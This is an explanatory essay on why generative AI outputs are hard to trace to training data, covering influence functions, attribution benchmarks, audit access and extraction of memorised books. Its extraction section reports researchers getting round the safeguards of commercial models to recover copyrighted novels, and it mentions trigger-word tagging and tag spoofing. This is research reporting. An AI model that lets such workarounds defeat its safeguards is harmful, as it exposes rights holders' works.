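# The link between inputs and outputs in generative AI, and why it is hard to audit

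## What lies between a generative model's inputs and its outputs?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Most of the text systems in public use, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model. This is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network is good at predicting how a piece of text continues. The model's output depends on two inputs: the training data and the prompt, which is the text the model receives when someone uses it.

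Developers can keep copies of a generative model's inputs and outputs. But an auditor, a court or a regulator usually wants to find out what in the inputs produced a particular output, and the copies are little help with that. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024), a survey of attempts to measure this connection, calls the causal relationship between training data and predictions "increasingly opaque and poorly understood".

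### From a sentence to the weights

Suppose a gardening website carries the sentence "Green tomatoes ripen faster in a paper bag with a banana." Few companies publish what would happen to this sentence next. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. In November 2026, it released six language models with their training data, code and logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on these models, documents each stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release.

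Before any training, the K2-Horizon team's software cleans the page, removes personal information and deletes duplicates, keeping the copy from the higher-priority source. Classifiers then score the page for quality. If it scores in the top tier and has more than 300 words, a program appends a few questions about the text, such as how often the letter g occurs, along with computed answers. Finally, the software shuffles the documents into a random order. The banana advice may also appear elsewhere in the pretraining data in another form. Other models generated roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of that data, partly from documents retrieved from the same web collection.

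In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict each token from those before it. Our sentence makes about a dozen tokens. If the model gives "banana" a low probability after "in a paper bag with a", the training algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight to raise that probability, and nudges it slightly. In its simplest form the step is

θ_new = θ_old − (η / B) · Σ ∇ℓₙ(θ_old)

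Here θ is the list of all the weights, B is the number of texts in the current batch, ℓₙ is the prediction error on the n-th of them, ∇ℓₙ (the gradient) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Σ means that the algorithm adds up the gradients of the whole batch before it moves anything. For the largest K2-Horizon model a batch holds 33.5 million tokens, so a twelve-token sentence supplies about one part in 2.8 million of one step, and pretraining takes 450,000 steps. The gradient also depends on θ_old, which means on everything the model has processed so far. (The method that the team used, AdamW, mixes in running averages of earlier gradients as well.)

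Forty times during pretraining of the largest model, the run went back past its latest saved copy to an earlier one, once by 4,217 steps, and the model lost whatever it had learned in the discarded steps. At the end, the team averaged the weights of four late copies and trained the result on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

At this point, a model is mostly good at continuing documents, and further training teaches it to answer requests. The team trained five copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each copy was trained in a different domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. The team then merged the weights of all five into one model and fine-tuned it (trained it again on a smaller set of chosen demonstrations).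 Little of this training concerns tomatoes, but every step changes the same weights that the gardening page changed. Another company may later fine-tune the model again, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that it can do so without knowing how the original was built.

### From a prompt to an answer

When a user types "How do I ripen green tomatoes?", the model usually receives more than those words. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core text, used in some chats with web search off, and does not publish the others. The programmer Simon Willison tracks changes to the published text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t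 want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that the September 2026 text for Claude Fable 5.1 included a new ban on reproducing lyrics, an instruction to be brief, and a slot for the current date. Because of the date, the same question asked on two different days is a slightly different input. When Willison asked the model about a rule missing from the published text, its answer described further instructions on memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic's page discloses.

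If search is on, software also fetches web pages and adds their text to the input. The gardening page can therefore reach the answer through the weights or through retrieval, and the words "paper bag" look the same either way. The model that answers can also vary. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, which has different weights.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through layers of arithmetic with the weights (61 layers in the largest K2-Horizon model), and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. If "banana" has a probability of 0.6 and "apple" 0.3, it picks "banana" twice as often on average. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so each choice changes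 the input to every later step. Many current models use this same procedure to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before answering.

In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Brando (2025) explains why generative models use randomness by contrasting them with older systems. A program that names the breed of a dog in a photograph has one right answer to find, but a program that must produce a picture of a dog has countless acceptable ones, so it has to represent a range of plausible outputs and pick from it.

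### The two links in notation

Both halves of the story fit on two lines:

θ = A(D, s)

y ~ p(y | x, θ)

In the line about training, D is the training data from every stage, s is the random choices made during training (the starting values of the weights, the order of the batches, the sampling in reinforcement learning), A is the whole training procedure, and θ is the finished set of weights. In the line about use, x is the entire input, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, and y is the output. p(y | x, θ) is the probability of y given that input and those weights, and ~ means "drawn at random from". For text, this probability is the product of one probability per token, each of which depends on x and the tokens already drawn.

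Training depends on randomness, s, as well as data, so two runs on identical data generally produce different weights. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a single draw from a distribution of possible models. Asking how a document affected "the model" could then refer to this particular model or to the typical model that such data would produce. *MAGIC* (2025) removes the ambiguity by holding the randomness fixed, which makes the behaviour of one specific model a definite function of its data.

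Reinforcement learning also complicates the notation, because the model generates part of D itself. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to calculate the effect of a training example that are equivalent for a fixed dataset. After cancelling the example's effect, we can either replay the later data exactly as they were or let the altered model act again and collect new data. Rege constructs a simple case in which the two calculations give effects of opposite sign, so the same example counts as helpful under one and harmful under the other. Anyone who asks for "the influence" of an example on a model trained this way has to specify which calculation they mean.

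### Equations, records and reasons

Public argument about whether anyone "understands" these systems tends to run together three sorts of knowledge.

Engineers know the equations for A and p, and the K2-Horizon team published theirs down to the step size. Developers can also have records of the inputs. K2-Horizon comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 saved copies of the models from different points in training. For prompts, Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2* states that using the Fable models requires 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring.

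Knowing why this output appeared means knowing a counterfactual, namely what y would have been if D or x had been different. In principle one could delete the gardening page, run A again several times, and see whether "banana" had become less likely, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that retraining on that scale is typically too expensive. The test might also show nothing. If thousands of other pages give the same advice, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they are the reason for the answer.

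The K2-Horizon team used other companies' models to write training data. Two of these, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kept mentioning a "desired oververbosity" level, as if obeying an instruction, though the examples contained no such instruction. The fault appeared in 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of the data. The team could check the text and rule it out as the source, so the phrase probably came from something in the two models' own training, but no record traced it back there. The team could still filter out these examples so that their own model would not learn to react to instructions its users never gave.

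Developers do sometimes connect a habit to a kind of data. The same team blamed a tendency to invent tool calls on malformed examples in an early training run. The team made this diagnosis by inspecting data after the behaviour appeared, and diagnosing a pattern is far from explaining why a model produced a given sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, describes how and why models behave in certain ways as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

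### Why no path from output to data exists

Brando's briefing, dated July 2025, calls the missing connection a traceability gap and gives three technical causes.

- **Random training order.** The algorithm takes small random batches and adjusts the weights after each, so the result depends on the path taken and is hard to run backwards. Good records help a lot here. The K2-Horizon team shuffled its data with fixed seeds, which let anyone repeat the shuffle, and gave two pairs of models identical batches at every step. An auditor could find out when the tomato sentence went in, though not what it did there.
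- **Weights shaped jointly.** Training optimises billions of weights together, each reflects the combined effect of many examples, and no one can easily trace an output to a subset of them. This looks like the hard part.
- **No built-in record of credit.** Scholarly writing has citations. A generative model has no component that assigns influence scores to training examples. Logging everything would not fix this by itself: for the largest K2-Horizon model, the change in each of 379 billion weights at each of 450,000 steps comes to about 170 quadrillion numbers, and they would show how the weights moved without showing what the movement later did to the odds of "banana".

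Brando attributes the gap to design choices and too little investment, not to an intrinsic limit of the technology, and calls it "solvable in principle through sustained research and institutional support". This is persuasive for missing records but less so for weights that many examples shaped jointly. The briefing partly concedes this. It describes the influence of any single example as diffuse, finds that existing attribution methods do not easily scale to the largest models, and proposes that attribution become a statistical measure instead of a yes or no. Research may one day show how much a page raised the odds of an answer, but that may not satisfy a claimant who wants confirmation that the answer came from that page.

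An auditor can trace a payment of 412 euros in a company's ledger to its receipt and bank statement because a clerk recorded a reference number when making the entry. The entries also add up, so removing this one lowers total spending by 412 euros, whatever else is in the books. A generative model has neither property. No one records which training pages shaped a given weight, and the effect of removing one page depends on all the others. This matters for enforcement because a missing receipt is an audit finding, whereas the link between a model's training data and its outputs is always missing, however careful the developer was, so its absence is no sign of wrongdoing.

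### What an auditor can see

The access a developer grants determines how much of D, s, θ and x an outsider can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the levels of access that much of the debate now uses.

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Chooses part of x, sees samples of y |
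| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Some values of p(y \| x, θ) |
| White-box | Weights, internal computations, the ability to fine-tune | θ |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | D and A, perhaps s |

An auditor with white-box access can hold every weight of a model and still not know whether the gardening page was in D. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues exclude code. Both note that such access typically leaves out the training data, so a law that grants auditors only "white-box access" would probably not get them the data. The 2024 paper also argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. That evidence is limited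 to p(y | x, θ) for the inputs tried. An outsider using a consumer app may not know all of x, since part of the system prompt is hidden.

Casper and colleagues found at the start of 2024 that outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had mostly been black-box. Training data were even harder to access. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office reported that the commercial developers it met disclosed only high-level information about their datasets, and many said only that the data were publicly available on the internet. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues reviewed 95 publications on the subject in *Tracing the Data Trail* and concluded in January 2026 that the life cycle of training data "remains opaque".

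## Can an output be traced back to the training data that caused it?

The counterfactual test for the gardening page compares the model with one trained without it. In the notation for training, the effect of a document z is

effect(z) = f(A(D, s)) − f(A(D∖z, s))

where D∖z is the training data without z, and f measures whatever needs explaining, such as the probability that the model gives to "banana". Researchers call this calculation leave-one-out. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, treat it as the gold standard but consider it infeasible to compute exactly, because every document needs its own training run.

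Researchers might also examine changes other than deletion. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture are different counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. Most people who ask where an answer came from have deletion in mind, but the fast methods start from a tiny change in weight.

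### Fifty pages that teach the same fact

Suppose fifty pages recommend the banana, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn the recommendation. Let v(S) indicate whether a model trained on a set of documents S learns it, so v is 1 if S contains at least one of the fifty pages and 0 if it contains none. Removing any one page leaves 49, so the effect of that page is 1 − 1 = 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives none of the pages any credit, even though removing all fifty takes v from 1 to 0.

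The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the credit differently. Documents are added to the training data one by one, and each is credited with the change in v when it is added. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In any order, the first of the fifty pages to be added raises v from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, and the other 49 get none. Each page comes first among the fifty in one-fiftieth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/50, and the values add up to 1.

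Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions about how to credit duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a reasonable allocation among a team of AI agents should treat an agent and its exact clone alike, and counts it as a failure that leave-one-out gives neither any credit. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) objects that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy, because it gives positive credit to each of two identical models even though either could be removed without loss.

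Which complaint is right depends on what the number is for. A scheme for paying authors needs shares that add up to more than zero, so it can't use fifty scores of zero. A developer who wants the model to stop recommending bananas needs to know that deleting one page will have no effect, and a score of 1/50 wrongly suggests that it would have a small one. The shares also depend on what everyone else publishes. If one author republishes her page nine times and the developer's software misses the duplicates, there are 59 pages and her share rises from 1/50 to 10/59.

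Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute anyway. According to *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, they require 2ⁿ training runs for n documents. For the fifty pages alone, that is about 1.1 quadrillion runs. Removing the whole group takes only one extra run, but it requires knowing which pages belong to the group, which is usually what an auditor is trying to find out.

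In a real model, knowledge is a matter of degree, and each page probably shifts the probability of "banana" a little. Small shifts are hard to see against the random differences between training runs, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this noise can overwhelm the signal. For example, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model on identical documents, varying only the order. In one of their settings, the copies answered about 78% of the test questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

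Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of "banana" varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the gardening page raises it by 0.1 points. To measure that difference by leave-one-out with a standard error of 0.05 points, a researcher would have to average about 20,000 runs with the page and 20,000 without it. MAGIC avoids the averaging by holding the random choices fixed, but the result then describes one particular run.

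### Estimating the effect without retraining

Most practical methods derive from the influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if a document were removed from its training data. The idea comes from robust statistics. Deng and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, whose experiments used small networks, with bringing it to deep learning.

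The derivation starts from a finished model. Training minimises the average error L(θ) over n documents, and if it has fully succeeded, the weights sit at the bottom of a valley, where the gradient of L is zero. Now give document z a small extra weight ε. The bottom of the valley moves by some small amount Δ, and the gradient has to be zero at the new bottom too:

HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

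H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the valley curves in every direction, and HΔ is the change in the gradient of L after a move of Δ. Each document has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n, and the weights move by (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z). To turn this into a change in the answer, let ℓ(q) be the model's error on the answer to a query q. Its gradient gives the change in error per unit of movement, so

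change in error on q ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Researchers usually drop the 1/n, which is the same for every document, and call the rest the influence score. This score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document gradient. A high score means the model would probably have been worse at producing this answer without this document.

Suppose a model has a single weight and 100 training documents. One document has a gradient of 3, the query has a gradient of 4, and the curvature is 2. Removing that document moves the weight by 3 / (100 × 2) = 0.015 and raises the error on the query by 4 × 0.015 = 0.06. If the curvature is 20, because the other documents constrain the weight more tightly, the same removal raises the error by only 0.006.

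Large language models don't meet the assumptions behind this derivation. Developers usually stop training before the weights reach the bottom of a valley. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that influence functions in neural networks approximate a different quantity in practice, roughly the effect of removing an example if the model's predictions had to stay close to what they were. The loss is also flat in many directions, so H has no proper inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction, but the accuracy of the scores is sensitive to that constant. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by averaging over many settings of the weights near the trained ones. They say their method is limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text.

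Size is an obstacle too. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with its 379 billion weights, H would have about 1.4 × 10²³ entries. The main methods each take a different shortcut:

- EK-FAC handles each layer of the network separately and rebuilds the layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with 34 million. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, a large advance in scale at the time. They scored only some of the layers and used word matching to narrow down the candidate documents.
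- TRAK uses random projection to compress each document's gradient, typically to a few thousand numbers, and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.
- TracIn does without curvature. It multiplies the two gradients at several saved copies of the model and adds up the results, weighted by the size and number of the training steps that each copy represents.
- SOURCE also follows the training run. It divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each.

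Redundancy also distorts these estimates. *Bergson* states that the methods in its library assume the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For the fifty pages, that sum is zero, but the true effect of removing them all is 1.

### A test on invented facts

To grade these methods, researchers need cases in which they already know which documents taught the model a fact. To create such cases, Yu and colleagues taught a model facts that exist nowhere else, in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, published in October 2026. In the main task, a new symbol stands for a function that returns the same made-up value for every input number. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training documents in seven genres, from tutorials to cheat sheets, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The test questions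 use a phrasing and a range of numbers that appear in none of these documents. A second task teaches sorting rules, for instance that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase to the Cedar queue.

The team varied N, the number of documents per fact, between 1 and 50. With fifty facts and N = 50, a method has to rank 2,500 documents. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that appear among the N top-ranked ones, and a random ranking scores 0.02. The amount of training per fact stayed nearly constant. The model trained on each fact about 200 times both at N = 1, with 200 passes over each document, and at N = 50, with four.

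As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. The models had learned the facts, since they answered every question correctly from N = 5 upwards. The team then added distractors, one-line documents that copy the phrasing of the test question and end in the right value but concern a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero at every N, and EK-FAC's fell too. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

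Plain keyword search did well in all of these settings. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and here the function's unusual name occurs in both the question and the right documents. For 2,500 documents, BM25 took about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took about 22 hours on one A100 chip.

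Yu and colleagues traced the failure to the way the methods turn gradients into scores. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Another possible measure of error is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

The better the model has learned a fact, the less the token that states it contributes to the score. Suppose a document contains the value that a function returns, and the model already predicts that token with p = 0.99. The factor (1 − p) is then 0.01. For a filler word predicted with p = 0.5, the factor is 0.5, so the filler word counts fifty times as much, other things being equal. The standard score also averages over all the tokens in a document, about 240 in this benchmark, and only a few of them state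 the fact.

The fix is to compute the document gradients with negative log-odds and average only the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top ten. The effect is clearest for Grad-Dot, the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients and ignores the Hessian. With distractors and fifty documents per fact, its recall was 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

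Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, which is a different matter from whether the answer depends on any one of them. When fifty documents teach the same thing, removing one may change nothing, so a tiny score for each could be correct as an estimate of leave-one-out. The repair may succeed partly by moving away from that counterfactual and favouring documents that contain the fact. Another experiment by the same team is therefore better evidence of causation. Using FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual statements, they removed the top-ranked documents as a group, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. A bigger fall means that the method had found documents that mattered. These are the results for the largest group removed:

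| Method | Fall in accuracy with the original score | Fall in accuracy with the repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

TRAK has no scores for individual tokens, so its repair uses only the log-odds change. Most of the improvement on this benchmark came from the log-odds change. Keeping only the top tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction.

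Evidence from pretraining also suggests that whole documents are often the wrong unit for tracing outputs. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers kept the documents and penalised short clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

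The benchmark has limits. Its answers are one token long, each model learned a single task, and in real use nobody has an answer key for deciding how many top tokens to keep. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 16 to 30 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that keyword search benefits from invented names that appear in few places.

Keyword search does worse on material without such names. Berdoz and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia summaries and another on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. Their method trains the finished model slightly towards a given output and slightly away from it, then picks the training passages whose error differs most between the two versions. To compare this with other methods, including the keyword search BM25, they trained each model for one more step on the passages each method picked and measured how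 much the probability of the output changed. With one Wikipedia passage, the change was 159% for BM25 and 134% for their method. With twenty literary passages, it was 104% for BM25 and 471% for their method. An author's style is probably spread over many passages and not tied to particular words. They also retrained the literary model without the top-ranked passages for four outputs, and the error rose most when they removed the passages their own method had picked.

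### Speed and accuracy

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces unavoidable errors at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and, more fundamentally, the definition of influence functions is flawed because a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

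In September 2026, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented a software library that runs several attribution methods on models with 110 billion parameters, using four H200 chips. On average, it is 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Most of the speed comes from estimating, for each layer, which of two exact ways of handling a gradient needs less arithmetic, and using that one. Both ways produce the same scores, so this choice does not make an inaccurate method more accurate.

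The test at 110 billion parameters also measured only speed. It scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens in all, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on roughly 15 trillion. Liu and colleagues checked accuracy on three smaller models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 512 short sequences, then replayed the training fifty times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and compared the predicted changes in error with the actual ones. This is a direct test against leave-one-out, and the best method did well on the smallest model, with a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But each run was only 16 steps long, and the replays followed the same training path, so the test did not capture the variation between independent runs.

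Some of the objections from 2025 now look weaker. The most accurate method in that test follows the training path step by step, so it does not require training to have converged. The log-odds repair suggests that part of the poor performance came from the scoring rather than the Hessian. More efficient computation can also improve accuracy indirectly by making it practical to keep more gradient entries. When Liu and colleagues kept 8,192 per layer instead of 512, the correlation improved on all three models. The objection to the definition still stands, since their test measured changes in error on validation text, not changes in what a model writes. The library can quickly score a page in the pretraining data of a 110-billion-parameter model, but nobody has yet checked such scores at that size by retraining.

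### Searching for sources instead

Other tools look for documents that resemble an output or support it, without testing the counterfactual. Matlin and colleagues use "contributive attribution" for the study of how training data shape a model's behaviour, and "corroborative attribution" for the search for sources that support an output. Each can identify documents that the other misses. A document can influence a factual answer without stating the fact, for example by teaching the model what sort of answer usually follows a certain kind of question. Conversely, each of the fifty gardening pages states the fact, but removing any one of them would not have changed the answer.

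OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds where stretches of a model's output appear word for word in the institute's published training data. A match proves that the words were in the training data. If the passage is long and unusual, the match is also strong circumstantial evidence that the model memorised it. A match for "in a paper bag with a banana" proves little about cause, because the phrase could be on hundreds of pages and the model might have put it together without any of them. The search also misses any source that expresses the same idea in different words.

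In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) try to find sources that an answer paraphrases. They rank documents by how well each supports the answer, and describe influence methods as addressing a "complementary causal question". They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then asked the models questions about the articles, some of them disguised or roundabout. To catch methods that merely match topics, they added "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, name and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven ordinary search methods placed a correct source in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model they trained for the task did so for 52.2%.

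The articles in this benchmark are invented, so a document that supports an output must also be its cause, or one of several variants of that cause. In real training data, a document can support an output without having caused it, so the ranking shows only support. The ranking model also learned from thousands of questions with known sources, which an auditor of a commercial model would rarely have. Even with that training, it failed to identify the source almost half the time.

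### Models that report their own sources

Developers could also build tracing into the model. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B includes a tool that links any part of its output to words in the prompt, human-readable concepts and training data. The link to concepts is exact, because the architecture computes each token's score as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. The link to training data is much looser. The software summarises the model's internal state for that part of the output, translates the summary into the coordinates of an index built by a different model, and returns the nearest training passages. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". For a gardening answer, it would return passages on similar topics, whether or not they had influenced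 the model.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tag its answers with the dataset they came from. It gives each of five datasets its own tag and trains the model on every example in two forms, one ordinary and one with a trigger word before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer adds the trigger word to a prompt, the model adds a tag after its answer. On held-out questions, the two models tested gave the right tag about 96% of the time.

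The tag could still be a good guess based on subject matter. The five datasets cover subjects as different as fictional authors, medical questions and hazardous knowledge, and a separate small model that only classified the finished answers did slightly better than DebugLM, at about 98%. Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by reducing answers to a single letter. The accuracy of the outside methods then fell sharply, while DebugLM kept most of its accuracy. This is some evidence that the tag is linked to what the model has learned, though the model still has access to the question when it picks a tag. In another test, they replaced the dataset tags with 199 separate tags for the fictional authors, and DebugLM again outperformed the outside methods.

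The approach cannot help with existing models, since the tags must be present during training. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn of tag spoofing, in which someone fine-tunes a model to name false sources. They measure accuracy by checking whether each tag matches the dataset that the question came from. To show that a tag identifies a cause, someone would have to retrain the model without that dataset and check whether the answers that carried its tag change.

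## Can outsiders tell from outputs what a model was trained on?

Influence scores and retraining require access to the training data or the weights. A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her books usually has neither, and the same is true of a patient worried about a hospital record or a regulator without powers of inspection. But they can type prompts and read the answers. They also only need to know whether the model was trained on a particular text, which is a simpler question than what caused an output. They can try to get the model to reproduce the text, or test whether it predicts the text unusually well.

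### Memorisation, extraction and resemblance

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its evidence included outputs in which GPT-4 continued Times articles almost verbatim for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the newspaper's prompts misused the product. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also infringes the newspaper's copyright, since anyone who measures it from exactly the right point and converts the length into letters can read the day's lead article.

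*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) defines memorisation for lawyers. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to generate that copy, and regurgitation is when the model generates it whatever the user intended. Memorisation happens during training, so the prompt only reveals what the weights already hold. The model itself would therefore be a copy under US copyright law, even if a filter blocked the output. Much of what a model learns falls outside this definition. For example, a model can learn a novelist's tone and the names of her characters from her books without memorising the books.

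An extraction result is convincing only if the model outputs far more of the text than the tester put in. The toothpick joke illustrates this requirement, because finding the article on a toothpick takes a measurement so precise that the instructions for it contain the whole article.

### How much of a book comes back

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text from 200 books could be extracted from 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

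The team moved a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 probabilities, one per token, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. The team counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%, and then calculated the share of the book these passages cover.

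As a control, the team ran the same procedure on books published after Meta had trained the models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold, and in one of the novels every other passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and effectively all of *1984*. For *The Alchemist*, the share was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B and between 4% and 6% in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta, the reported share was below 0.4% in every model, although the book is in Books3. Because memorisation varies so much between books, an average can be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, so a defendant can truthfully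 call memorisation rare even when a plaintiff can cite a book like *1984*.

In the most extreme case, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words from the opening of the Harry Potter book and got back nearly all of it, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The prompt was too short to supply the text of a 300-page novel, so the toothpick objection fails for this book and this model.

Commercial systems are harder to test because they have safeguards against reciting books and may not reveal token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore tried to obtain the text itself. In August and September 2025, they tested four systems on thirteen books and on a control novel that appeared after all four training cutoffs. The only text they supplied from each book was a short snippet from its beginning. They counted only near-verbatim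 passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the team had got round their safeguards. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
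| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, and each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one, so the table is not a ranking. This book was also unusually easy to recover. Most of the experiments on books in copyright recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from any of the four systems for the control novel or for *The Duchess War*, an ordinary entry on the list. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote at length about the book's characters and events but produced no passage long enough to count, which is resemblance under the definition for lawyers.

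### How long a match has to be

The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). The advice about green tomatoes and bananas is eleven words long, so even if a model learned it from the gardening page and repeated it perfectly, the match would be too short to meet that standard. Owners of headlines, slogans and short poems have the same difficulty.

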